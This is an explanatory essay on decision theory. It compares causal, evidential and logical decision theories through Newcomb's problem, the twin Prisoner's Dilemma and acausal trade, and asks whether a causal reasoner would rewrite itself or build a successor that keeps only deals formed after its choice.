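# Whether Agents Would Modify Themselves to Keep Acausal Deals, and Which Deals They Would Keep

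## Acausal deals, successors and three ways to evaluate a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. A choice usually matters only through its effects, and theorists who disagree about the foundations of decision theory still agree about what to do. They disagree when somebody has predicted the agent's choice, or when somebody else runs the same reasoning. The choice then carries information about what the other party does, which the agent cannot affect, and theorists dispute whether the agent should consider that information when choosing.

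Acausal deals fall in this disputed area. In an acausal deal, each party does its part because of what it infers about the other's reasoning. The parties don't communicate, and nobody enforces the terms. An agent that weighs only the effects of its acts has no reason to do its part, since nothing it does will affect the other party.

Such an agent may still have a reason to become a different kind of agent. In informal discussion, people interested in decision theory have suggested that an agent that is good at computing counterfactuals (working out what would happen if it did one thing or another) may find it useful to turn itself into an agent that keeps acausal deals, or to build one, but only for deals that start after it makes that choice. They gave no proof. The suggestion was a correction to a stronger thesis, that acausal dealing is "instrumentally convergent", meaning useful for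 almost any goal, so that capable agents would generally arrive at it. The argument was that an agent can understand a theory on which such deals make sense and still not follow it. It needs an incentive to change, and if it looks only at effects, that incentive can come only from what happens after the change.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case in 1960, according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. In the version used in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt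 and Belardinelli, 2023), the predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases. A problem is called "Newcomblike" if some other part of the situation depends on a prediction or a copy of the agent's decision procedure.

All three of the theories that matter here have the agent maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. They differ over which probabilities to use. Write D for the agent's decision, d for one of its options, O = o for what it has observed, and U for utility. Under causal decision theory (CDT) the agent picks the option with the highest value of

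E(U | do(D = d), O = o).

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models. It means setting the act to d from outside while leaving everything the act does not cause unchanged. A causal counterfactual is what would happen under that operation. In Newcomb's problem, the act does not cause the contents of the box, so they stay the same. If the agent assigns probability q to the million being there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever q is, so a CDT agent takes both.

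Evidential decision theory (EDT) drops the "do":

E(U | D = d, O = o).

The agent imagines learning that it does d and considers how good that news would be. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the case of an agent that is 95% confident in the prediction. Taking one box has an expected value of 950,000 and taking both has 51,000, so an EDT agent takes one box. With these prizes, it would do so at any confidence above 50.05%.

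Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family with three main members: timeless, functional and updateless decision theory. An LDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. MacDermott and colleagues give a formula for the functional version. With R for the rule that takes the agent from what it observes to what it does, and r for one such rule, the agent maximises

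E(U | do(R = r)).

The predictor's forecast depends on the agent's rule, so changing the rule changes both the forecast and the act. An agent whose rule is to take one box gets the million in 99 cases out of 100, so an LDT agent takes one box.

The causal graphs of MacDermott and colleagues show how EDT and LDT agents reach the same act by different routes. In their graph, one arrow runs from the agent's rule to its act and another runs from the rule to the prediction. CDT sets the act from outside, which cuts the arrow between rule and act, so the act is no longer evidence about the prediction. EDT conditions on the act and leaves that arrow in place, so the act is evidence about the rule, and through the rule about the prediction and the money. LDT sets the rule itself, which changes both the act and the prediction.

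After more than fifty years of argument, nobody has settled which verdict is right. The best-known argument for one-boxing, put as the taunt "why ain'cha rich?", is that one-boxers nearly always leave as millionaires and two-boxers almost never do. The textbook's reply on behalf of two-boxers is that people who fly business class are also richer on average, which is no reason to buy a business-class ticket. Similarly, one-boxers got rich because somebody put a full box in front of them. Two-boxers also argue that a friend who had seen inside the opaque box, and who wanted the agent to get as much money as possible, would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw.

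MacDermott and colleagues also describe a variant in which EDT and LDT choose differently. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, will take that box alone. An EDT agent that sees the million learns nothing more from its own act, so it takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would. The LDT formula above has no term for what the agent has observed, so an LDT agent picks the rule that does best over the problem as a whole. That rule is "take only the full box", because the predictor fills the box for an agent that follows it. This feature of LDT is called updatelessness, which means choosing a whole policy from the standpoint of an earlier state of belief and following it whatever one learns later.

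An EDT agent can foresee this problem. In one of the textbook's exercises, the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays 100,000, and the reader has to explain why EDT favours paying. If the agent refuses, it will see the contents and take both boxes whatever it sees, so on the 95% figures it expects about 51,000. If it pays, it takes one box without knowing the contents and expects 850,000 after the payment. It therefore pays to keep its later self from seeing the contents and taking both boxes.

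### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In the second test case, the agent faces a duplicate of itself instead of a predictor. The two choose whether to cooperate or defect without communicating, and each cares only about its own score. The table lists the agent's score first in each cell.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

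The other player is an exact copy of the agent. MacDermott and colleagues describe the two as having identical source code. In their description, the agent knows that the code yields the same policy for both, but it can find out what the policy does only by deciding.

A CDT agent defects because nothing it does now can causally affect q, the probability that the copy cooperates. Whatever q is, defecting is worth 2q + 1 and cooperating is worth only 2q. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and score 1. An EDT agent treats its own cooperation as conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates, so it compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. An LDT agent makes the same comparison because it regards the two acts as one output appearing in two places.

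The evidential case for cooperating weakens gradually as the copy becomes less exact. If the agent thinks the other will match its choice with probability m, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth 3 − 2m, so an EDT agent cooperates only when m is above 0.75. That threshold depends on the payoffs. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses an example with prison terms and an 80% chance of a match. Each prisoner gets one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. Staying silent then has an expected sentence of 2.4 years, compared with 4 for confessing.

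MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent could choose its rule, as LDT agents do, and still reason about that rule with ordinary physical causation. Such an agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor examined the agent and its forecast is therefore a physical consequence of the rule. This reasoning does not extend to the agent's copy. Both get their rules from the same source code, but physically altering what the code compiled to in the agent would not change the copy. The agent's choice governs the copy only on a logical reading, where altering what the code does means altering what it does everywhere. Working out what would happen then involves a logical counterfactual, and theorists have yet to explain satisfactorily what it would mean for a fixed procedure to have an output that it does not have.

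People hardly ever meet exact copies of themselves, but MacDermott and colleagues note that AI systems can, since others can duplicate or inspect their code. This is partly why writers on AI are interested in the problem.

### What counts as an acausal deal

Suppose two parties in separate rooms each have a button. Pressing it costs the presser $1 and gives the other party $10. They cannot talk, they will never meet, and nobody will find out who pressed, but each has a good description of how the other makes decisions. If both press, each gains $9. If neither presses, neither gains anything. If only one presses, it loses $1 and the other gains $10. If each presses because it infers that the other's choice will match its own, they have made an acausal deal.

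The calculation has the same form under all three theories. Let p be the probability that the other party presses if this agent does, and p′ the probability that it presses if this agent does not. Pressing is worth 10p − 1 and holding back is worth 10p′, so the agent should press when p − p′ is greater than 0.1. For a CDT agent, this difference is always zero because its button has no causal connection to the other party's decision. An EDT agent bases the difference on the correlation between the two decisions, and an LDT agent bases it on how the other party's forecast depends on the agent's own decision procedure. If the other party forecasts correctly 80% of the time and presses only for those it expects to press, EDT and LDT agents would both put p at 0.8 and p′ at 0.2, and both would press. If the other party presses for everybody, p and p′ are equal under every theory, so its press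 is a gift and there is no deal.

*Acausal Trade* (2025), an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, describes the idea more broadly than this example requires. The parties may have no direct evidence of each other's existence, one may live in the other's future, and they may want different things. In the entry's toy case, one agent cares about having time and another about having space, and each might find itself in a world rich in the resource that only the other can use well. Each does better on average if both have a policy of serving the other's goal when that happens. The parties do need to predict each other, which they might do by reading source code, running a simulation, or reasoning generally about what a competent agent with certain goals would do.

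One objection is that a party could always back out at the last moment. The entry answers that a good enough forecaster would have foreseen this and would not have pressed. That answer works only where the forecast tracks what the party ends up doing, and it won't persuade a CDT agent already in the room, because holding back still saves the dollar whatever the forecaster foresaw.

An ordinary contract gives that CDT agent a causal reason to press. Suppose a court would take $5 from any party that failed to press. Failing to press would then save $1 but cause a loss of $5, so the agent would press without considering anyone's inferences. Reputation and the prospect of future dealings work the same way. *Acausal Trade* excludes all of these, along with retaliation, from the pure case.

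Threats can also rest on mutual prediction. *Is acausal extortion possible?* (2022), a question that a newcomer posted to LessWrong, distinguishes extortion by its use of a negative incentive. The source is weak, but the distinction does not depend on anyone's authority. In the button case, each party ends up $9 better off than if the other had never existed. A party that gives in to a threat, because it predicts that someone would harm those who refuse, ends up worse off by the same comparison. An agent could be disposed to keep deals without being disposed to give in to threats, since the two dispositions concern different acts.

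Two parties also don't have a deal just because they behave alike. The textbook discusses a story that tobacco companies once promoted, in which a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Two carriers of the gene might both smoke, and each one's smoking would be some evidence that the other smokes. But neither smokes because of anything it has inferred about the other, so they have no deal. On the textbook's numbers, an EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking is evidence that it has the gene. An LDT agent has no reason to quit, because the gene doesn't run or predict anyone's decision procedure, so the agent's choice doesn't affect whether it has the gene.

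### Successors and commitments

In a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns about the game today, but the predictor will not study the agent until next week. The agent could rewrite its decision procedure so that it will take one box, or build a machine that takes one box to play in its place. It could also leave its procedure alone and have the transparent box locked until the game is over.

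The parent is the agent that makes today's choice, and the successor is the agent that it builds or turns itself into. In self-modification, the successor replaces the parent. A commitment is an act that fixes what the agent or its successor will do later, even if doing it then looks worse than the alternative. The rewrite, the machine and the lock are engineered very differently, but they pose the same choice. Each is an ordinary act that the parent performs today and evaluates by its current theory. Each determines what will happen in front of the boxes, where the parent might have done something else if it had decided afresh. The predictor responds to what will happen there, so the prize is the same whether code or a lock brings it about.

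A single commitment amounts to creating a successor that differs from its parent in one situation, and creating a successor amounts to making a commitment for each situation it could meet. The two still differ in practice. A parent that survives alongside its successor may interfere with it, outsiders can check a lock more easily than rewritten code, and a botched rewrite may change the agent's goals as well as its way of deciding. These differences affect the drawbacks of a commitment and whether anyone believes it, but they don't change the form of the argument.

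In MacDermott and colleagues' graphs, the parent's act sets the successor's rule, whereas an agent already standing at the boxes can set only its own act. A parent that reasons causally can therefore have a reason to care which rule its successor follows, provided that it acts early enough. Decision theorists call the agent that a CDT agent would choose to become "son-of-CDT", and the agent that an EDT agent would choose to become "son-of-EDT". These names don't specify how the successor decides. It might follow its parent's theory, one of the other theories, or a mixture that nobody would have designed from scratch.

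### The premises of the claim

The claim summarizes an argument with four premises. The button example, with a parent about to send a successor into one of the rooms, can illustrate all four.

1. The parent judges possible successors by expected results. It has no attachment to its own way of deciding, and if a successor that presses the button would bring in more of what the parent wants, it prefers that successor. Skill at counterfactuals enters here, because the parent has to work out how others would treat an agent that does not exist yet.

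2. The conduct of other parties depends on what the successor is. The party in the other room presses if it forecasts that the successor will press, and otherwise holds back. If it would do the same thing whatever the parent sent in, a successor that presses only loses a dollar.

3. The parent can bind. Once the successor is in the room, holding back would save $1 and cost nothing that a causal reckoning can find, and the successor has to press all the same. A parent that could merely resolve to press, and was free to reconsider on the spot, would offer the other party nothing to rely on.

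4. The parent's own kind of counterfactual fixes which dependences it counts when it compares successors. A CDT parent counts the other party's conduct as depending on the successor only where the choice of successor causes that conduct. An EDT parent counts whatever its choice is evidence for, and an LDT parent counts whatever runs or predicts its procedure. The restriction to deals that start after the choice enters the argument through this premise, by way of a parent that reasons causally: a party that made its forecast and pressed its button last year did so before there was any choice of successor to respond to.

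## Why an agent that reasons causally would replace itself

Suppose a CDT agent will play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself that hasn't been made yet. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses this case to show that the agent has a reason to change its own decision procedure. If the agent leaves its procedure alone, it and its copy will both defect, and each will score 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy before the copy is made, the copy will have the new procedure too. Both will then cooperate and score 2, so the agent rewrites itself.

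The agent reaches this conclusion by ordinary causal reasoning. Rewriting itself before it is copied causes the copy to cooperate as well. The agent still believes that cooperating during the game would have no effect on the other player. Once the copy exists, the agent can no longer settle what both players do. Soares and Fallenstein point out that anyone who could reprogram the agent at that stage should, by causal reasoning, make it defect.

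The agent also has to be careful about which players its successor will cooperate with. Suppose it expects to meet its copy with probability c and otherwise an unrelated player who defects. A successor that cooperates with everybody scores 2 against the copy and 0 against the stranger, for an average of 2c. An unmodified agent scores 1 against either, so cooperating with everybody is an improvement only if c is above one half. A successor that can recognise its copy, and cooperates only with it, averages 1 + c, which is better than staying unmodified whenever c is above zero.

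### Newcomb's problem with a successor

The same reasoning applies to the version of Newcomb's problem where the parent hears about the game a week early. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, will scan the successor after the parent has built it. The parent can send in an unmodified CDT agent, which will take both boxes, or a successor that will take only the opaque one.

| Successor | If the predictor is right (99%) | If the predictor is wrong (1%) | Expected value |
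|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

The difference is $979,000, and a parent that cares only about money would pay up to that amount for the change. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) says that a CDT agent would readily bind itself in this way if it could.

This is consistent with a CDT agent taking both boxes once it faces them. By then its choice can't affect the probability q that the million is there, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. A week earlier, the parent's choice determines q. Building a one-boxer makes q 0.99, and leaving the agent alone makes it 0.01. The parent gives up $1,000 to raise the chance of a million by 98 percentage points, which is a good trade by causal standards.

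For a predictor with accuracy a, the change is worth

(2a − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

At 90% accuracy, the gain is still $799,000. It stays positive as long as accuracy is above 50.05%, which is also the threshold above which an EDT agent already facing the boxes would take only one. The thresholds match because an agent that acts before the scan can causally influence the prediction, while the EDT agent's choice is only correlated with it.

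The same incentive can lead a parent to build a successor that refuses blackmail. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer has a program that will publish damaging material, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the agent can stop it. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. A CDT agent that finds the program running pays, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000, so she can blackmail it safely. If her predictions are perfect, an agent that would refuse is never blackmailed. If she mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so becoming a refuser is worth up to $100. Above an error rate of 0.1%, it is worth nothing. The incentive disappears at a much lower error rate here than in Newcomb's problem, because a single mistake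 costs the refuser a thousand times what paying would have cost.

### When the argument applies

The parent has to foresee the problem and be able to bind its successor. The other party has to respond to how the successor is built, and the benefits of the change have to outweigh its drawbacks. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) compares a causal agent that can make unbreakable resolutions with Gloria, an agent that takes whichever decision goes with the best outcome for agents who decide that way. If both hear about Newcomb's problem before the predictor moves, the causal agent can resolve to take one box, and they do equally well. If neither hears about it until afterwards, the causal agent sees no point in resolving anything, so it takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000, while Gloria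 still takes one box and nearly always gets $1 million.

Partial foresight is enough to give the parent some incentive. If it thinks there is a 1% chance of meeting the predictor, becoming a one-boxer is worth 1% of $979,000, or $9,790. This suggests that an agent with no specific warning could still benefit from binding itself now to take one box in any Newcomb problem it meets. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the decision theorist Schwarz says that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn endorses this idea, but Schwarz himself is unconvinced. He describes Newcomb's Revenge, a game in which a demon fills the opaque box only for agents that would take both boxes in the ordinary problem. Everybody takes both boxes in the Revenge game, so agents committed to one-boxing in the ordinary game leave with $1,000 and the rest leave with $1,001,000. If this demon is also right 99%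 of the time, being a one-boxer costs $980,000 on average, almost exactly what it gains in the ordinary game. An agent with no idea which game is likelier therefore has no reason to bind itself.

A reader of Schwarz's post objected that people constantly judge each other's character to decide whom to trust, which resembles Newcomb's problem, whereas demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so everyday cases may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. The reader is probably right that such demons are rare, but that is a belief about what the agent is likely to encounter, so general commitments still depend on some foresight.

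An agent that foresees the game but cannot bind itself gains nothing by making a resolution. The predictor scans an agent that will reconsider at the boxes and take both, so the expected value stays at $11,000. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that an agent should treat its future acts like the acts of another agent, because it directly controls only what it does now. If so, a resolution is only advice to an agent that will have good reason to ignore it. A rewrite that takes hold only nine times in ten, and otherwise leaves the old procedure in place for the predictor to find, still adds $881,100 to the expected value.

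A commitment can do harm if the other party doesn't respond to it. Yudkowsky discusses a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen, in which Row moves first and Column second. The payoffs below list Row's score first and use descriptive names in place of McClennen's labels.

| | Column honours | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row guards itself | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column scores higher by exploiting, whether Row trusts or guards. Row expects this and guards, so both score 2. If Column binds itself to honour and Row knows about it, Row trusts and Column scores 3. But if Row doesn't know, Row still guards and Column scores 1, its worst result. Column should therefore bind itself only if it thinks Row is more likely than not to find out. Yudkowsky notes that Column would do better to commit to honouring only if Row trusts. That commitment gives Row an even stronger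 reason to trust, and if Row never learns of it, Row guards, so Column exploits and still scores 2.

An agent that would otherwise replace itself may not do so if the rewrite costs too much. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting the predictor, one-boxing is worth $979, so an agent would not spend $1,000 on the rewrite. Some agents might also count the change itself as a loss. Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent so attached to clear thinking that no prize could make up for abandoning it. (He reports that Isaac Asimov once said he would take only the box with the thousand dollars.) Such an agent values its procedure for its own sake and doesn't judge successors by what they would earn.

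### Self-recommendation and binding

Philosophers developed most of the argument before anyone applied it to programs that can edit themselves. Soares and Fallenstein credit Brian Skyrms (1982) with the observation that choosing a procedure for making decisions is itself a decision problem, so one can ask whether an agent that follows a given theory would choose to keep following it. They call a theory that fails this test "not self-recommending", a phrase they take from Skyrms and Christopher Meacham (2010). CDT fails the test when the agent foresees a Newcomblike problem and can act before the other party does. If only ordinary problems lie ahead, a CDT agent has no such reason to change.

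Simon Burgess deserves part of the credit for applying this to commitments. Soares and Fallenstein cite his 2004 article for the point that a CDT agent would pay for the chance to commit itself. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite it when they offer a CDT agent two commitments. The first is to take a single box, and it takes effect before the prediction. The second is to give up smoking in a version of the tobacco companies' story that has a lesion in place of the gene. The agent accepts the first and rejects the second, since giving up smoking would not remove the lesion. So a CDT parent isn't simply trying to resemble the agents that tend to do well, since it doesn't want to become a non-smoker even though non-smokers also live longer in that story.

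Binding can be useful even when no predictor is involved. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, studied puzzles in which an agent faces infinitely many decisions. For instance, an agent might gain a little each time it accepts one more of something, but lose everything if it never stops. They found that the ability to make binding commitments can save even perfectly rational agents from sure losses. Schwarz reports their conclusion that an ideally rational agent needs this ability, and he is somewhat sympathetic to it. He adds that Meacham compared this conclusion to the idea that an ideally rational agent needs to be able to randomise, which Meacham thought clearly false but Schwarz has defended.

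Yudkowsky (2010) claims that a causal or evidential agent that can either keep its theory or modify itself to imitate a timeless decision-maker will choose to imitate one "on a large class of problems". Timeless decision theory is his own member of the LDT family. For the causal agent, he relies on Newcomb's problem. For the evidential agent, he uses a drinks trial in which choosing an ice cream on the day is evidence about who has won a prize, but committing to a flavour before the trial is not.

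Yudkowsky's argument establishes that a CDT agent would give up pure CDT, but it leaves open how far the successor's reasoning would differ. The agent chooses between only two procedures, and Yudkowsky concedes that a causal agent might prefer a third. He knew of no formal way to compare the expected utility of whole procedures, so he could argue only from particular problems. An agent can also imitate a timeless agent without reasoning like one. The rewrite Yudkowsky describes for Newcomb's problem is plain CDT plus an instruction to take only the opaque box if that problem comes up.

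The successor might even be a CDT agent with different goals, as Schwarz suggests in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's article. In the game against a copy, a lone defector scores 3 and a lone cooperator 0. If an agent cares about its copy's score as much as its own, cooperating gives a total of 4 instead of 3 when the copy cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 when it defects, so the agent cooperates by ordinary causal reasoning. The same approach would work in the box problem if the parent gave its successor a distaste for the transparent box that outweighed $1,000. Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. A parent with purely selfish goals might hesitate, because the successor would also act on that concern when the parent gets nothing in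 return.

### Whether self-replacement counts against CDT

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that a CDT agent should bind itself to one-boxing if it gets the chance early enough. Schwarz calls this uncontroversial. People disagree about whether it counts against CDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd that an agent would pay to be rid of a theory of rational choice, since such a theory is supposed to identify the best thing to do. Yudkowsky calls a decision procedure "reflectively inconsistent" if an agent using it wishes that it had a different one. The functional decision theory that he and Soares defend is meant to avoid this. An agent following it acts as it would have committed itself to act, so it doesn't need to bind or rewrite itself in advance. As far as they know, such an agent never has a reason to replace itself in a problem they consider fair.

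Causal decision theorists reply that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. A sensible person who was offered a million dollars to believe that the sky is green might arrange to believe it, even though the belief would be false. Allan Gibbard and William Harper took this view of Newcomb's problem in 1978. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, they observe that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, "then irrationality will be richly rewarded". Derek Parfit gave a well-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens a man's children to make him open a safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though it makes him act irrationally.

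In James Joyce's version of the reply, which Yudkowsky also quotes, Rachel takes both boxes and Irene takes one. Rachel admits that she would rather have been Irene's type, because people of that type find a million dollars waiting for them. But she says that wishing for Irene's options doesn't mean endorsing Irene's choice. Yudkowsky answers that Rachel would be just as happy to be anyone who takes one box, for whatever reason, and that taking one box is something an agent decides to do.

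Yudkowsky, however, concedes a good deal to defenders of CDT. In his Alphabetical Box case, a superintelligence that can read thoughts will kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. An agent that could edit its own code would adopt an alphabetical rule for this choice. Yudkowsky denies that this makes choosing alphabetically rational, or that it shows anything wrong with considering consequences. Critics of CDT must therefore grant that a reason to replace a theory is not enough to refute it, since someone can devise a situation that punishes agents for following any given theory.

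Yudkowsky therefore limits the criticism to "decision-determined" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent decides, or would decide, in the choices it faces within the problem, and not on how it decides. Newcomb's problem qualifies if the predictor bases its action only on which boxes the agent will take. (Robert Nozick's original version doesn't quite qualify, because his predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to flip a coin.) The Alphabetical Box doesn't qualify because the superintelligence responds to the agent's reasoning. Causal decision theorists could insist on a narrower standard, under which outcomes may depend only on acts the agent has already performed. Yudkowsky agrees that no procedure can beat CDT on such problems.

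Much of the dispute is therefore about which standard is right. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if agents don't choose which decision procedure they run, they do choose what they do, and the predictor rewards people for what they will do. Schwarz replies that his Revenge game looks as fair as Newcomb's problem, since each demon favours agents with a certain disposition. Yudkowsky and Soares can exclude the Revenge game, because it rewards agents for what they would do in a different problem. But they admit that they have no precise definition of fairness, and they describe a case that their rough definition handles badly. In it, somebody punishes everyone who acts the same way as a copy of a certain FDT agent. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet that agent can never escape it. Without a better definition, the claim that CDT fails by a fair standard rests on judgements about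 particular cases.

Defenders of CDT also distinguish binding from choosing. On Schwarz's account, an agent that has bound itself makes no decision when it reaches the boxes, but only carries out its earlier plan. A rational agent can therefore end up taking one box, although no agent can rationally *decide* to take one box at that point. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, draws a similar distinction between intending and doing. He compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle, in which a person wins a prize if she intends tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow. She wins whether or not she then drinks it, so she has a reason to form the intention but no reason to drink.

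The usual model for binding oneself is Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens would change what he wanted. Yudkowsky gives a causal theorist's explanation of how the agent in Newcomb's problem differs. The agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 both before and after the prediction. It binds itself to influence the predictor and doesn't expect its preferences to change. This answers the objection that CDT agents have unstable preferences, but these agents can still prefer one plan as a whole and then have good reason, at each step, to do something else.

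Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, devised a case that illustrates this. Schwarz discusses it as Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

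| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet the prediction was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet the prediction was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet the prediction was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet the prediction was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

If we hold the prediction fixed and compare whole plans, each plan that bets on the predictor being right does worse than one that bets against it. Taking one box and betting that the prediction was right does worse, whichever prediction was made, than taking two and betting that it was wrong. Taking two boxes and betting that it was right does worse than taking one and betting that it was wrong. Yet when it is time to bet, an agent that trusts the predictor should obviously bet that the prediction was right. Schwarz accepts this mismatch. He says that evaluating whole plans assumes the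 agent controls its later choices, which it doesn't unless it binds itself. A causal theorist who agrees has to grant that the best plan and the best acts can differ even though the agent's basic desires stay the same and it learns nothing relevant in between.

Some philosophers think this gives too little weight to an agent's earlier decisions. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy and the Division of Deliberative Labor*, holds that someone who acts on an earlier decision is in rational control of what she does, because the decision has a kind of authority over her later conduct and doesn't simply force her to act. If that is right, a committed one-boxer need not be an automaton. But Ferrero is writing about how people ordinarily carry out their decisions, and a CDT agent at the boxes could still ask why an earlier decision should outweigh the $1,000 in front of it.

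David Gauthier held, more radically, that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, then the acts it produces are rational too. Soares and Fallenstein cite his 1994 work as a forerunner of theories that choose whole policies. On Gauthier's view, a parent that is right to build a one-boxer has built an agent that acts rationally when it leaves the $1,000 behind, so nobody has to say that a rational agent should want to become irrational. But it is also rational to install the alphabetical rule when a child's life depends on it, and to take the drug when a robber is in the house, so Gauthier's principle would make the alphabetical choice rational, along with whatever the drugged man does. His defenders can accept those results or restrict the principle to dispositions whose benefits come only from the acts they lead to. The restriction would exclude the alphabetical rule, but it relies on much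 the same idea of fairness that Yudkowsky and Soares have been unable to define.

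## Which deals the replacement keeps

A CDT agent that has decided to replace itself still has to pick a replacement. Yudkowsky compared only two candidates, while Soares and Fallenstein work out what the agent would choose if it could adopt any procedure. They start from a longer version of the game against a copy.

At t = 1, a CDT agent has a chance to modify itself. At t = 2, somebody copies it. At t = 3, the agent and its copy each get a chance to modify themselves. At t = 4, they play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before.

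If the agent considers the matter at t = 1, it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, because the copy will get the rewritten code. Suppose instead that it first considers the matter at t = 3. Let x be the probability that the copy will rewrite itself to cooperate. The agent treats x as fixed, even if it is quite sure that the copy will make the same choice it does. Rewriting is then worth 2x and leaving its code alone is worth 2x + 1, so it leaves its code alone. The copy does the same calculation, and both defect.

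The agent wants the same thing at both times, and the rewrite would lead to the same scores at both, but the agent counts different facts as consequences of its choice. The copy's code is one of those consequences at t = 1 but no longer is by t = 3. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences combined with its way of working out counterfactuals. A CDT agent's target changes over time because the agent reassesses at every moment which things it can no longer affect.

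An agent that foresees this drift has a reason to stop it, because some of the choices it would make at t = 3 are bad when judged from t = 1. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent at time t would therefore turn itself into an agent that always does what would have been best by a causal counterfactual drawn at t. This rule has to cover later rewrites too. If the agent only added an instruction to cooperate at t = 4 and kept judging rewrites as before, it would delete the instruction when it had the chance at t = 3.

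An agent that doesn't stop the drift can end up paying twice. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an entry in an online reference work, describes a CDT agent expecting a visit from Newcomb's predictor. The agent might pay an assistant $100 to stand nearby and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the transparent box behind. If it later had an unexpected chance to send the assistant away, it would pay another $100 to do so, even if it believed that the predictor had foreseen all this and left the opaque box empty. It would then take both boxes and finish with $800, which is the $1,000 in the transparent box minus the two payments.

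The rule also has a compact form. Write S for the successor and s for one possible design. The parent picks the design with the highest value of

E(U | do(S = s)).

A design can affect this value through the successor's actions and through other parties' reactions to the design. Because of the "do", the parent counts a reaction only if the choice of design causes it.

### The 7am line

In Arbital's version of the result, a CDT agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am, and at 9am a predictor will use a scan of the agent to forecast its choice in Newcomb's problem. The agent wants its successor to take one box if the scan is due at 8am, but both boxes if the scan took place at 6am.

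The predictor can forecast the successor's choice equally well from a 6am or an 8am scan, because the 6am scan lets it foresee the 7am rewrite and deduce what the new agent will do. But the parent thinks its choice of successor can affect only a forecast based on the 8am scan. If the scan took place at 6am, the parent regards the contents of the box as settled, just as a CDT agent standing at the boxes does, so a two-boxer looks $1,000 better. The parent therefore builds a two-boxer, the predictor foresees this, and the successor nearly always leaves with $1,000.

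The successor likewise cooperates with a clone made from it after 7am but defects against one made at 6am. At 7am, the 6am clone also gains the ability to modify itself and adopts the same new procedure. The two are then identical again, but they still defect against each other.

The parent doesn't have to list the problems its successor will meet, because one general rule covers them. Arbital states the rule as "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am", and calls an agent that follows it son-of-CDT. Logical decision theorists think the successor's algorithm generally amounts to this rule, but Arbital doesn't offer a proof. Soares and Fallenstein's formulation is a safer definition, because it refers directly to what a causal counterfactual drawn at t would recommend. Arbital's formula describes how such an agent behaves in the familiar problems.

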